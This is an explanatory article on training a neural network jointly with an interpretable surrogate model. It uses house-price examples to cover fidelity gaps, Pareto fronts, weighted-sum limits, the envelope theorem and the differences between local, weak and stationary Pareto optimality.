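# Training a machine learning model together with its interpretable surrogate: multi-objective optimisation and locally Pareto-optimal solutions

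## What are surrogate models and Pareto trade-offs?

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple model, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, that imitates the outputs of a more complex one so that people can understand roughly what the complex one does. Practitioners usually fit the surrogate after the complex model is finished. A smaller line of research explores training the two together, which lets the complex model change so that the surrogate fits it better. This can make the complex model less accurate, and deciding how much accuracy to give up is a problem of multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with several goals at once when no single solution is best for all of them.

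### A network that prices houses

Suppose an estate agency uses a neural network to estimate the price of a house from its description. The network performs a long chain of small calculations using thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network's estimates are close to the recorded prices of past sales. A surveyor could see every parameter and still not know why the network priced a particular house at $350,000. A model that is accurate but hard to interpret is called a complex model or "black box".

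The agency can get a readable stand-in for the network by running many houses through it and fitting a linear formula to the prices it predicts, not to the sale prices. This formula, called a surrogate, might be $100,000 plus $2,000 for every square metre of floor area. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the general method as choosing, from a family of readable models, the one that minimises disagreement with the complex model plus a penalty for complexity. The penalty is included because a formula with hundreds of terms would be no easier to read than the network.

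The formula above is a global surrogate because it covers all the data. A local surrogate covers only the area around one input, and the two can differ considerably. If the network prices houses of 100, 150 and 200 square metres at $310,000, $350,000 and $530,000, an extra square metre adds about $800 between 100 and 150 square metres and $3,600 between 150 and 200, while the global formula gives $2,000 everywhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method for building local surrogates, to explain single predictions of any classifier or regression model. LIME generates variations on the input, runs them through the complex model, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and fits a linear formula with few terms to the results.

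Both kinds are post-hoc explanations when someone makes them after training and leaves the complex model unchanged. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* that this approach usually offers no recourse if the explanation is poor. The agency could price houses with a readable model instead of the network, but perhaps less accurately.

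Research on surrogates began with models that had already been trained. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik fitted decision trees to trained neural networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Later work also adapted the model to the surrogate. In an early example, *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), Wu, Hughes and colleagues trained networks so that small trees would approximate them well.

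### Prediction loss and the fidelity gap

Two errors matter here. The prediction loss is the complex model's error against the true answers. For prices, the usual choice is the mean squared error:

prediction loss = (1/N) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

N is the number of houses, xᵢ the description of house i, yᵢ its true price and f(xᵢ) the network's price for it; Σ means adding up over all the houses. (When a model sorts things into classes, a different formula, cross-entropy, normally takes the place of the squared error.) The fidelity gap puts the surrogate's output g(xᵢ) where the true price was:

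fidelity gap = (1/N) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

Here are both for four invented houses, with prices in tens of thousands of dollars.

| House | Floor area (m²) | True price | Network | Formula | Squared error of network | Squared difference between network and formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 150 | 37 | 35 | 40 | 4 | 25 |
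| 4 | 200 | 55 | 53 | 50 | 4 | 9 |
| Mean | | | | | **2.5** | **9** |

Taking square roots converts these numbers back to dollars. The network's prediction typically differs from the true price by about $16,000, and the formula's prediction typically differs from the network's by $30,000. The formula in the table is already the straight line that best fits the network's four outputs, so no other slope and starting price would bring the gap below 9. To reduce it further, the agency must either accept a more complicated surrogate or change the network, as joint training does.

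House 3 accounts for most of the gap, which the mean does not show. The size of a fidelity gap depends on the inputs over which it is measured. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the same effect with local surrogates of a small classifier. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhoods he sampled, but 0.1094 close to the inputs the surrogates were meant to explain.

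Neither of the two errors measures how well the formula predicts true prices. Its mean squared error against the true prices of these houses is 9.5. A straight line fitted directly to those prices would have a lower error, 8.05, because it would not pick up the network's mistakes. Burger warns that a surrogate may reproduce a model's errors, and that fidelity and real-world accuracy therefore need separate checks.

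Several papers use "fidelity" to mean the gap itself, so lower is better. Plumb and colleagues use it this way, as do Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, whose "Global Fidelity" is the second formula above. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos, 2025) reports improvements in fidelity of more than 99%, meaning that an error fell by that much.

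Other papers define fidelity so that a higher number means a closer match. Craven and Shavlik define it as the percentage of test cases that the tree and the network put in the same class, and their trees scored between 85.7% and 95.9% on four datasets. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. It reports an R² of about 0.65 for a linear surrogate of a small network trained on Californian house prices, measured over the middle 80% of the income range. The invented formula's gap of 9 corresponds to a higher R², 0.93, because the network's four prices have a variance of 134. R² doesn't depend on units, whereas a gap of 9 is hard to interpret without knowing that the prices are in tens of thousands of dollars.

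### Dominance and the Pareto front

The agency wants both errors to be small, but past a certain point, reducing one increases the other. If the network were a straight line, the gap would be zero, but the prediction loss would be at least 8.05, the loss of the best straight line. Many compromises lie between that extreme and the original network. Suppose the agency has trained five candidate pairs of model and surrogate and measured them all on the same four houses.

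| Candidate | Prediction loss | Fidelity gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the original network and its formula | 2.5 | 9 | Pareto-optimal |
| B: a network pushed a little towards a straight line | 3 | 4 | Pareto-optimal |
| C: a similar network, less well trained | 3.5 | 5 | Dominated by B |
| D: a network pushed further | 5.5 | 3 | Pareto-optimal |
| E: a straight line fitted to the true prices, serving as both model and surrogate | 8.05 | 0 | Pareto-optimal |

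One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C because its loss and gap are both smaller, so someone who cares only about these two numbers has no reason to pick C. A does not dominate C, because its loss is lower but its gap is larger. A solution is Pareto-optimal (also called "efficient" or "nondominated") if no available solution dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of results of all Pareto-optimal solutions, which here are A, B, D and E.

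A Pareto-optimal candidate can still do badly on one objective. E is Pareto-optimal because no other candidate has a gap of zero, even though its pricing is by far the worst of the five. Pareto optimality also depends on which candidates are available. A sixth candidate with a loss of 2.5 and a gap of 3 would dominate A, B, C and D. It is easy to check all five candidates, but a neural network has far more possible settings than anyone could list, so researchers working on joint training usually settle for locally Pareto-optimal solutions, which no nearby solution dominates.

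### Adding the objectives together

The front leaves the agency with a choice, and an optimisation routine normally needs a single number to minimise. The simplest way to get one is a weighted sum:

weighted sum = w × prediction loss + (1 − w) × fidelity gap

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy counts and stays fixed throughout training. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos trained a network and a linear surrogate on a sum of this form. Plumb and colleagues also added a fidelity term to the prediction loss, in their case for local surrogates. They varied the term's strength on a housing dataset and obtained a series of networks that balanced accuracy and fidelity differently.

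With w at 0.5, the five candidates score 5.75, 3.5, 4.25, 4.25 and about 4.03, so B wins. A wins when w is above 0.91, and E wins when it is below 0.44. C never wins, as expected. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) restates the standard theorem that whatever minimises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, as long as every weight is positive.

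But D never wins either, even though it is Pareto-optimal. It beats B only when w is below 0.29 and beats E only when w is above 0.54, and no weight meets both conditions.

A plot of the candidates shows why. With prediction loss on the horizontal axis and fidelity gap on the vertical axis, the best results lie towards the bottom left corner. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler out from that corner until it first touches a point. The weight sets only the ruler's tilt. Where the front bows towards the corner, as at B, the ruler can touch each point first at some tilt. Between B and E, the front bows away from the corner. D lies beyond the straight line joining B and E, so the ruler always touches one of them before D.

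*ParetoChat* (2026) uses the usual terms, calling the points of a front that a weighted sum can reach "supported" and those it misses "unsupported". If the entire front bulges outwards, a weighted sum can reach only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows. Trying more weights does not help. An agency that increased w from 0 to 1 in tiny steps would see its results jump straight from E to B, and might conclude that nothing lay between them.

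There are other ways to turn two objectives into one. The agency could limit the gap to, say, 3 and minimise the prediction loss among the candidates within that limit. This selects D. De Weer and colleagues note that a suitable limit exists for every Pareto-optimal solution, although setting it too low leaves no solution.

Outward bulges do occur when people train models. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied simple networks, with purely linear calculations, that had to learn several prediction tasks through one shared layer too narrow to serve them all. In their example with three tasks, the achievable results form four curved surfaces. The solution that treats the tasks most evenly sits in a valley where three of the surfaces meet, and no choice of weights reaches it. Weighted sums tended to miss the balanced compromises, which are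 often what people want from such a method.

Their tasks were all predictions, so a network paired with its surrogate is a somewhat different case. With squared errors and a linear surrogate, the prediction loss and the smallest achievable fidelity gap are both convex functions of the network's outputs, meaning that the error of a weighted average of two sets of outputs is never greater than the same weighted average of their errors. If the network could produce any outputs, its front would therefore have no outward bulge, and weighted sums could reach all of it. But a real network has limited size and may be unable to produce a weighted average of two sets of outputs even if it can produce each of them. Its front may bulge outward as a result, but we cannot tell from the theory alone whether it does or by how much.

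## How does joint training differ from explaining a finished model?

Post-hoc explanation adjusts only the surrogate, while joint training also adjusts the complex model. In the formulas below, θ stands for all the network's parameters and φ for the surrogate's. The estate agency's formula has two parameters, the starting price of $100,000 and the $2,000 per square metre. The prediction loss, loss(θ), depends only on the network, while the fidelity gap, gap(θ, φ), depends on both models.

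| Approach | What it adjusts | Problem it solves |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | φ | Minimise gap(θ₀, φ), where θ₀ is the finished network |
| Weighted sum | θ and φ | Minimise w × loss(θ) + (1 − w) × gap(θ, φ) |
| Two-level | θ and φ | Minimise both loss(θ) and gap(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) is the φ that makes gap(θ, φ) smallest |

In the post-hoc problem, θ₀ comes from ordinary training, which minimises loss(θ) alone, without a term for the surrogate. If the surrogate is linear, fitting it is a least-squares regression with the network's outputs as the targets. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos minimised the weighted sum. Charalampakos and colleagues posed the two-level problem, in which the upper level is a search for networks that do well on both objectives, without merging them into one number. The lower level pairs each candidate network with the surrogate that fits it best. In all three problems,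 true prices enter only through loss(θ), so the surrogate's parameters serve only to match the network.

### What the lower level adds

The nested problem that Charalampakos and colleagues pose has the same Pareto-optimal solutions as a single-level search that minimises loss(θ) and gap(θ, φ) over both sets of parameters, because the lower level minimises the upper level's second objective. They nevertheless describe the nested problem as more intricate than earlier uses of multi-objective optimisation, because it creates a feedback loop that makes the network more explainable.

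A network and surrogate that are Pareto-optimal in the plain search are also Pareto-optimal in the two-level problem. The surrogate must be the best fit to the network, because otherwise swapping in the best fit would reduce the gap without affecting the prediction loss, and the new pair would dominate the old one. The pair therefore meets the lower level's condition. Every other pair that meets this condition is also in the plain search, where no pair dominates this one.

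Conversely, a pair that is Pareto-optimal in the two-level problem is also Pareto-optimal in the plain search. If another pair in the plain search dominated it, replacing that pair's surrogate with the best-fitting one for its network could not increase the gap, so the resulting pair would still dominate. The resulting pair would also meet the lower level's condition, so the original pair could not have been Pareto-optimal in the two-level problem. This argument requires every network to have a best-fitting surrogate, and one always exists when the surrogate is linear and the errors are squared.

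In the house example, if the original network's formula started at $110,000 instead of $100,000, the loss would still be 2.5, but the gap would rise from 9 to 10. Unlike the plain search, the two-level problem excludes this worse pair, but the pair could never have been on the Pareto front.

Minimising the weighted sum also fits the surrogate as closely as possible, because for any given network the sum is smallest when the gap is smallest. The solutions are therefore Pareto-optimal in the two-level problem, as long as w is strictly between 0 and 1. This approach also has the feedback loop, since the gap is part of what the network is trained to minimise. The 2025 method differs in that it balances the objectives with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which chooses new weights at each step, instead of fixing w in advance.

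Nesting would matter if the two levels had different objectives. Suppose the agency penalised its formula for every extra term, as LIME does, but the upper-level objective included only the squared differences. A plain search could reduce those differences by choosing a long formula that would not be optimal at the lower level, so the two problems could have different solutions.

### How the surrogate affects the network's gradient

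Gradient descent needs to know how the gap responds to a small change in the network's parameters. In the two-level problem, such a change has a direct effect, because the network's outputs move, and an indirect one, because the best-fitting surrogate moves as well. The chain rule adds them up:

d gap(θ, φ*(θ)) / dθ = ∂gap/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ) × ∂gap/∂φ

At the best fit, ∂gap/∂φ is zero, since otherwise a small adjustment to the surrogate would reduce the gap further. The last term therefore vanishes, and the gradient is the same as if the surrogate were held fixed. This is the envelope theorem. *Machine-Learning-Compatible CALPHAD-type Optimization from Phase Equilibria by Auto-differentiation* (2026) uses it to save memory and computation when fitting thermodynamic models.

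If the network's price for house 3 rises from $350,000 to $351,000 and the formula stays the same, the gap falls from 9 to 8.7525. Refitting changes the formula to $100,000 plus $2,002 per square metre, which lowers the gap only slightly further, to 8.7518. Almost all of the improvement comes from the change in the network, and refitting contributes an even smaller share when that change is smaller.

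The theorem requires an exact best fit, which the published algorithm does not compute. Each round, the algorithm holds the network fixed and moves the surrogate one gradient step towards a better fit. It then holds the surrogate fixed, calculates the weights and moves the network one step. The surrogate usually lags a little behind the network because the network keeps changing.

*Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) shows that, if the objective is smooth and the best fit is unique, such a lag causes an error in the gradient of at most a constant times the distance between the current surrogate and the best one. In the house example, the correct gradient of the gap with respect to house 3's price is −2.5 per $10,000. A formula that starts $10,000 too high gives −3, and one that starts $5,000 too high gives −2.75,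 so halving the error in the formula halves the error in the gradient. The lag should shrink as the network changes more slowly towards the end of training.

The algorithm therefore never calculates how the surrogate would respond to a change in the network. It alternates between the two models, taking the same steps as a plain search. This shortcut would fail if the two levels had different objectives. As Ablin and colleagues show, the surrogate chosen at the lower level would then not minimise the upper-level objective, so the last term of the chain rule would not be zero.

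A linear surrogate can avoid the lag, because least squares gives the best fit directly. At each training step, Plumb and colleagues sampled points around an input, fitted a linear model to the network's outputs there as a local surrogate, and differentiated through the whole fit. They penalised the same squared errors that the fit minimises, so by the envelope theorem they would have got the same gradient by treating the fitted coefficients as constants.

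Whichever method the agency uses, it can also compute an exact refit of the surrogate after training. This refit solves the post-hoc problem for the new network, and it cannot increase the gap on the data used for the fit.

### Joint training explains a different model

Joint training produces a different network, which may give different answers from the original for the same inputs. The surrogate describes this new network, so a smaller gap between the two does not mean that the surrogate explains the original network better.

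For example, candidate E from the earlier table is the straight line with a gap of zero. Its formula, $95,000 plus $2,120 per square metre, values house 3 at $413,000, while the original network values it at $350,000. As an explanation of the original network, E's formula would have a gap of 10.45. This is worse than the post hoc formula's gap of 9, which is the lowest any straight line can reach on that network.

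This limit also sets a minimum on how much the network must change. Measured by typical distance, which is the square root of the gap, every straight line is at least $30,000 from the original network. Candidate B, with its gap of 4, is only $20,000 from its own formula. B's prices must therefore differ from the original network's by at least $10,000, because otherwise B's formula would be less than $30,000 from the original. In general, reducing the typical distance by some amount requires changing the network's predictions on the same data by at least that amount. Charalampakos and colleagues also tried a version that penalises the network for departing from an ordinarily trained one. This penalty can discourage unnecessary changes, but the minimum still applies.

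The explanations can also change. Plumb and colleagues ran LIME at one point in a housing dataset, on an ordinary network and on one trained for local fidelity. On standardised scales, the effects of distance from employment centres and property tax were −0.4 and −0.3 for the ordinary network, and −0.2 and −0.1 for the other. Some of this difference may reflect the poor fit of the first explanation, because the gap between the explanation and the network's predictions around that point was 1.15 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the other.

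None of this is a problem if the agency prices houses with the new network, because its customers then get an explanation of the model that valued their houses. It would be a mistake to keep using the original network and present the new surrogate as its explanation.

### Access, cost and the choice of surrogate

Joint training requires training data with true answers and the ability to change the network's parameters. Fitting a surrogate to a finished model requires only inputs and the model's outputs for them, so it also works on models that someone else built.

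The strongest case for post-hoc explanation is an audit. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, studied risk scores without being able to run new cases through the models that produced them. They fitted readable models to recorded scores, minimising the same squared error as in the post-hoc problem. To check the method, they labelled 126,457 police stops with a known scoring rule for weapon possession, which gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The surrogate they fitted to these labels recovered the three weights and gave the other features zero weight.

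They then examined COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using data the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a public records request in Florida. They compared a surrogate of the score with a second readable model trained on the recorded outcomes. The surrogate assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the outcome model did. Tan and colleagues caution that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination, and their statistical test suggested that the data lacked important features COMPAS used. Joint training could not have replaced this audit, even with full access to COMPAS, because it would have produced a different score from the one the Florida county had used.

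Post-hoc fitting also takes less computation. It adds one fit at the end, and trying another kind of surrogate takes only one more. In every round, the two-level method computes separate gradients for the loss and the gap, updates the surrogate and calculates the weights. Changing the surrogate or the compromise between loss and gap generally means training the network again. For Plumb and colleagues, the computation needed to refit exactly at every step grew with the cube of the number of features. Their alternative version, which varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, halved the time per step on a dataset with 90 features. Even so, their networks were small enough to train in a few minutes on a desktop processor.

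Explaining a finished model allows a wider choice of surrogate than joint training does. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) search among ordinary decision trees for explanations of a model that they leave unchanged. An ordinary tree sends each input down one branch or another, so its output jumps at the boundary and gradient descent cannot adjust where the boundary lies. Charalampakos and colleagues therefore allow only differentiable surrogates, such as linear formulas or trees with gradual splits.

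This restriction comes from the surrogate's gradient step, not from the two-level problem itself. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) proved that the envelope formula holds for any set of options, wherever the minimum has a derivative. In principle, a training routine could find the best tree in each round, treat its outputs as constants and update the network. But finding the best tree is difficult. The common CART method builds trees with rules of thumb, as Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, and does not optimise any overall objective.

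### When changing the model is worthwhile

The case for joint training is strongest when an organisation is building its own model, has to explain it, and finds that every readable surrogate fits badly. Changing the network can then reduce the gap further, and may reduce accuracy only slightly. Rudin discusses the "Rashomon effect", Leo Breiman's name for the observation that many different models often predict about equally well. Ordinary training picks one of them without considering how easy it is to imitate. If they include a network that a simple formula can follow closely, joint training could find it.

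Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used a related approach at a much larger scale in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters that makes its predictions through a layer of human-understandable concepts. The model has no surrogate, but the reasoning is similar, because methods applied after training have to explain a model that was never trained to support the explanation. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. On average, the model scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller training runs covering a thousandfold range of computation, the performance lost to interpretability did not grow with scale.

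Rudin instead concludes from the Rashomon effect that people should often use a simple model rather than a black box. If many models are about equally good, some are probably simple enough to read directly. She argues that this holds for most tables of data in which the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. House prices are an example, since two homes with the same description can sell for different amounts. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear method for estimating probabilities. She says neural networks have a clear advantage in areas such as image recognition and language, where the input largely determines the answer. An agency with a spreadsheet of past sales should therefore try a small decision tree, or a formula that adds up one curve per feature, before training a network and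 a surrogate together.

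## What is a locally Pareto-optimal solution?

A locally Pareto-optimal solution is one that no nearby solution dominates, even if one further away does. Two papers on surrogates use the term but define nearness differently. Charalampakos and colleagues, who train a network and its surrogate together, compare a network with others whose parameters are almost the same. Joshi and colleagues, who search for decision trees that explain a fixed model, compare a tree with others whose scores are slightly better.

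### Nearby parameters

Charalampakos and colleagues call a network locally Pareto-optimal if its parameters have a neighbourhood in which no other setting dominates them. A neighbourhood is a region that extends in every direction around a point, such as everything within a certain distance of it, and it can be as small as we like.

A made-up network with a single parameter, t, shows how this works. Suppose that its prediction loss L₁, and its fidelity gap L₂ with the best-fitting surrogate, are:

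L₁(t) = the smaller of (t + 2)² + 1 and (t − 1)²

L₂(t) = the smaller of (t + 1)² + 1 and (t − 2)²

Each error has two local minima. The loss has minima of 1 at t = −2 and 0 at t = 1. The gap has minima of 1 at t = −1 and 0 at t = 2.

| t | Prediction loss | Fidelity gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 5 | Not locally Pareto-optimal |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | Locally Pareto-optimal only |
| −1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Locally Pareto-optimal only |
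| −1 | 2 | 1 | Locally Pareto-optimal only |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Locally Pareto-optimal only |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Pareto-optimal |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Pareto-optimal |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Pareto-optimal |

Between −2 and −1, a small increase in t raises the loss and lowers the gap, and a small decrease does the opposite. Every t in this range, including both ends, is therefore locally Pareto-optimal. But both errors are at least 1 throughout the range and only 0.25 at t = 1.5, so t = 1.5 dominates every point in it. Moving from −1.5 to 1.5 in small steps would mean passing through a loss of about 2.78 and, later, a gap of the same size.

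Another such stretch lies between −2/3 and 1/3, excluding the ends. Within it, increasing t lowers the loss towards its valley at 1 but raises the gap away from its valley at −1. Again, t = 1.5 dominates every point in the stretch. Only the values from 1 to 2 are Pareto-optimal.

The distance to the nearest dominating solution can vary a lot. For t = −1.5, that solution is at about t = 0.88, a distance of 2.38. The solution at t = −0.65, with a loss of 2.723 and a gap of 1.123, is dominated by one only 0.04 away, at t = −0.69, with a loss of 2.716 and a gap of 1.096. It is still locally Pareto-optimal because nothing dominates it within, say, 0.03. Calling a network locally Pareto-optimal is therefore a weak claim unless the size of the neighbourhood is given.

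### Nearby scores

Joshi and colleagues use a different pair of objectives, and higher is better on both. "Correctness" is the probability that a tree gives the same answer as the complex model, so it measures fidelity. The explainability score is higher for small trees and for trees built from features the user has marked as easy to understand.

The user also chooses two numbers, called slacks, one for each score. A tree is locally Pareto-optimal if no other tree within the slacks dominates it. Another tree is within the slacks if neither of its scores is higher than the first tree's by more than the slack for that score. Suppose X, Y and Z are the only trees available, and the slacks are 0.05 for correctness and 5 for explainability.

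| Tree | Correctness | Explainability | Window extends to | Dominating tree inside the window | Locally Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 10 | 0.85 and 15 | Y | No |
| Y | 0.82 | 12 | 0.87 and 17 | None | Yes |
| Z | 0.90 | 20 | 0.95 and 25 | None | Yes |

Y qualifies as locally Pareto-optimal even though Z beats it on both scores, because Z beats it by too much to fall inside the window. Joshi and colleagues deal with this by requiring that no tree in the final set dominates another, so Y stays in the set unless the search finds Z.

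For Z to disqualify Y by itself, the slacks would have to be at least 0.08 and 8. Both must be wide enough, so with a correctness slack of 0.20 and an explainability slack still at 5, Z remains outside the window. Slacks of zero make every tree locally Pareto-optimal. If the slacks are larger than the highest possible scores, every dominating tree is inside the window, so only Pareto-optimal trees qualify.

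A tree that meets the definition is therefore either Pareto-optimal or far from it, because any tree that dominates it must improve at least one score by more than that score's slack. The guarantee rules out small missed improvements but not large ones, and a user would probably want the reverse.

The slacks in the published experiments were less restrictive than they look. The correctness slack was between 0.017 and 0.023 on the four main benchmarks, which in each case amounts to ten more samples on which the tree matches the model. The explainability slack was 5. On three of the four, every feature had the same weight and a tree could contain at most five questions, so the explainability score was 20 minus the number of questions, and a slack of 5 covered the whole range of scores. On those three, a tree could dominate a locally Pareto-optimal one only by matching the model on more than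 ten additional samples.

The window definition makes sense for trees because they have no equivalent of a tiny change in t. If we treated each tree as a separate point, it would have a neighbourhood containing no other tree, so every tree would be locally Pareto-optimal. Networks do change gradually, so both definitions can apply to them. With slacks of 0.5 on each error, the network at t = −1.5 is also locally Pareto-optimal under the window definition. With slacks of 1 it isn't, because t = 1.5 is then just inside the window.

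If errors vary continuously with a network's parameters and both slacks are above zero, the window definition is the stricter of the two. A network that is not locally Pareto-optimal in its parameters has dominating networks arbitrarily close to it. Their errors are also arbitrarily close to its own, so some of them fall inside the window, and the network is not locally Pareto-optimal under the window definition either.

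### Which properties imply which

Two further properties often appear in place of local Pareto optimality, and people sometimes confuse them with it. A solution is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other solution is strictly better on every objective at once. It is Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. (An objective's gradient lists its slopes, one for each parameter.)

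A weakly Pareto-optimal network can be almost useless. If a network prices every house at $0, a formula that also gives $0 matches it exactly, so the fidelity gap is zero. No network can have a gap below zero, so none is strictly better on both objectives, and the $0 network is weakly Pareto-optimal. Its prediction loss on the four houses from earlier is 1,444.5. Candidate E, the straight line fitted to the true prices, also has a zero gap, but its loss is 8.05.

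The $0 network isn't even locally Pareto-optimal, because adding a few dollars to every price reduces the loss and leaves the gap at zero. Charalampakos and colleagues define local Pareto optimality correctly, in terms of dominance, but then explain it using the weak version, in which no nearby solution is better on all objectives. Ta (2024) shows that standard MGDA, the algorithm they use, can converge to solutions that are only weakly Pareto-optimal, and notes that people often overlook this.

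Sampaio (2025) proves in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* that a solution is Pareto-stationary exactly when no direction slopes downwards for every objective. If a weighted average of the gradients is zero, the same weighted average of the slopes is zero in any direction, so the slopes cannot all be negative. The converse uses Gordan's theorem, a result about systems of linear inequalities. With two objectives, Pareto stationarity means that the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or that at least one of them is zero.

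At a Pareto-stationary point, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. Charalampakos and colleagues mistakenly write that all the gradients are zero there. At t = 1.5 in the example above, the slope of the loss is 1 and the slope of the gap is −1, so their equally weighted average is zero although neither slope is. If both slopes had to be zero, the example would have no stationary points, because the loss is flat only at −2 and 1 and the gap only at −1 and 2. *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs* (2014), by Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri, who introduced MGDA, gives the correct definition. The mistake does not affect the 2025 algorithm, which correctly minimises the length of the weighted average.

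The table shows what follows from each property, assuming that the objectives have gradients.

| If a solution is… | Pareto-optimal? | Locally Pareto-optimal? | Weakly Pareto-optimal? | Pareto-stationary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Locally Pareto-optimal | Not always: t = −1.5 | – | Not always: t = −1.5 | Yes |
| Weakly Pareto-optimal | Not always: the $0 network | Not always: the $0 network | – | Yes |
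| Pareto-stationary | Not always: either example | Not always: the $0 network | Not always: t = −1.5 | – |

A Pareto-optimal solution is also locally and weakly Pareto-optimal, because under either definition fewer rival solutions can disqualify it. The last column holds because, if every objective sloped downwards in the same direction, a small enough step that way would improve them all, so the solution would be neither locally nor weakly Pareto-optimal. *Newton’s Method for Multiobjective Optimization* (Fliege, Graña Drummond and Svaiter, 2008) proves this for any solution that is weakly Pareto-optimal within some neighbourhood, a condition that both kinds meet.

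The converse fails, as Sener and Koltun (2018) also warn in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. A Pareto-stationary solution can lack all three other properties. Suppose the two errors are 5 + x − y² and 5 − x − y² when the parameters x and y are close to zero. At x = y = 0, the slopes in x are 1 and −1 and both slopes in y are zero, so the point is stationary. Yet changing y to 0.1 lowers both errors from 5 to 4.99. This improvement doesn't show up in the slopes because it depends on the square of the change in y.

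### When local is as good as global

These distinctions largely disappear if every objective is a convex function of the parameters. Fliege and colleagues note that every locally Pareto-optimal solution is then Pareto-optimal. If a distant solution dominated a locally Pareto-optimal one, then by convexity, moving a small fraction of the way towards it would improve at least one objective and worsen none. A nearby solution would therefore dominate the local one, which contradicts local optimality.

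Convexity also makes stationarity more informative. In *Point Convergence Analysis of the Accelerated Gradient Method for Multiobjective Optimization*, Yin (2025) lists the standard results that every stationary solution is weakly Pareto-optimal if all the objectives are convex, and Pareto-optimal if they are all strictly convex, with no flat or straight stretches. Fliege and colleagues show that convexity alone doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimality, using an example where one objective always equals 1 and another equals t. Both are convex and every t is stationary, but none is Pareto-optimal, because a smaller t always dominates.

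A neural network's error is generally not convex in its parameters, even when it is convex in its outputs. For example, consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, where the correct output is the input itself. Both a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 give zero error, but their average, a = b = 0, outputs zero for every input.

This is another reason researchers who train networks settle for local solutions, though they don't always say so. *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021), for example, uses "Pareto optimum" to mean a local one by default. The training algorithms can't guarantee even a local optimum. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that the algorithms' convergence proofs establish only stationarity for neural networks.

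### What local optimality leaves open

A network can be locally Pareto-optimal and still be far from the true Pareto front. Yin measures the shortfall with a merit function, which gives the largest amount by which another solution beats the current one on every objective at once. At t = −1.5 the shortfall is 1, because both errors are lower by 1 at t = 1.5. If the left-hand valleys were 100 further to the left and 1,000 higher, t = −101.5 would be locally Pareto-optimal with a shortfall of 1,001.

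For convex objectives, Sampaio shows that the shortfall is at most the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients, multiplied by the distance to the furthest solution that minimises some weighted sum of the objectives. When the weighted average is zero, so is the shortfall. Without convexity, this bound can fail, as it does at t = −1.5. The only limit that needs no further assumptions is that neither error can be negative, so a network with a loss and a gap of 1.25 cannot fall short by more than 1.25.

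Measuring the errors more carefully near a solution would not show whether a better one exists elsewhere. In the example, the two errors around t = −1.5 are exactly 1 higher than those around t = 1.5, but their slopes and curvature are identical. An agency that had trained only the network at t = −1.5 could not tell from them that a better valley existed, let alone how many there were. It could train the network again from different starting points, and if one result dominated another, it would know that the dominated one was not Pareto-optimal. But even if none of the later results dominated the first, a solution that did could still exist.

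Counting valleys would also be misleading, because many contain the same network. Rearranging the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. A layer of 10 units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

Even a solution on the true Pareto front may not suit the user, as with candidate E, which prices houses poorly. Sener and Koltun note that when each of two solutions is better on a different objective, we cannot rank them without knowing how much each objective matters. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes a partial remedy by Lin and colleagues. They observed that MGDA finds just one of many Pareto-optimal solutions, and extended it to produce a varied set for the user to choose from. A solution that isn't Pareto-optimal may also be good enough. For example, if the agency can accept a loss and a gap of up to 1.5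 each, the network at t = −1.5 will do.

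## How does gradient descent look for one, and where does it stop?

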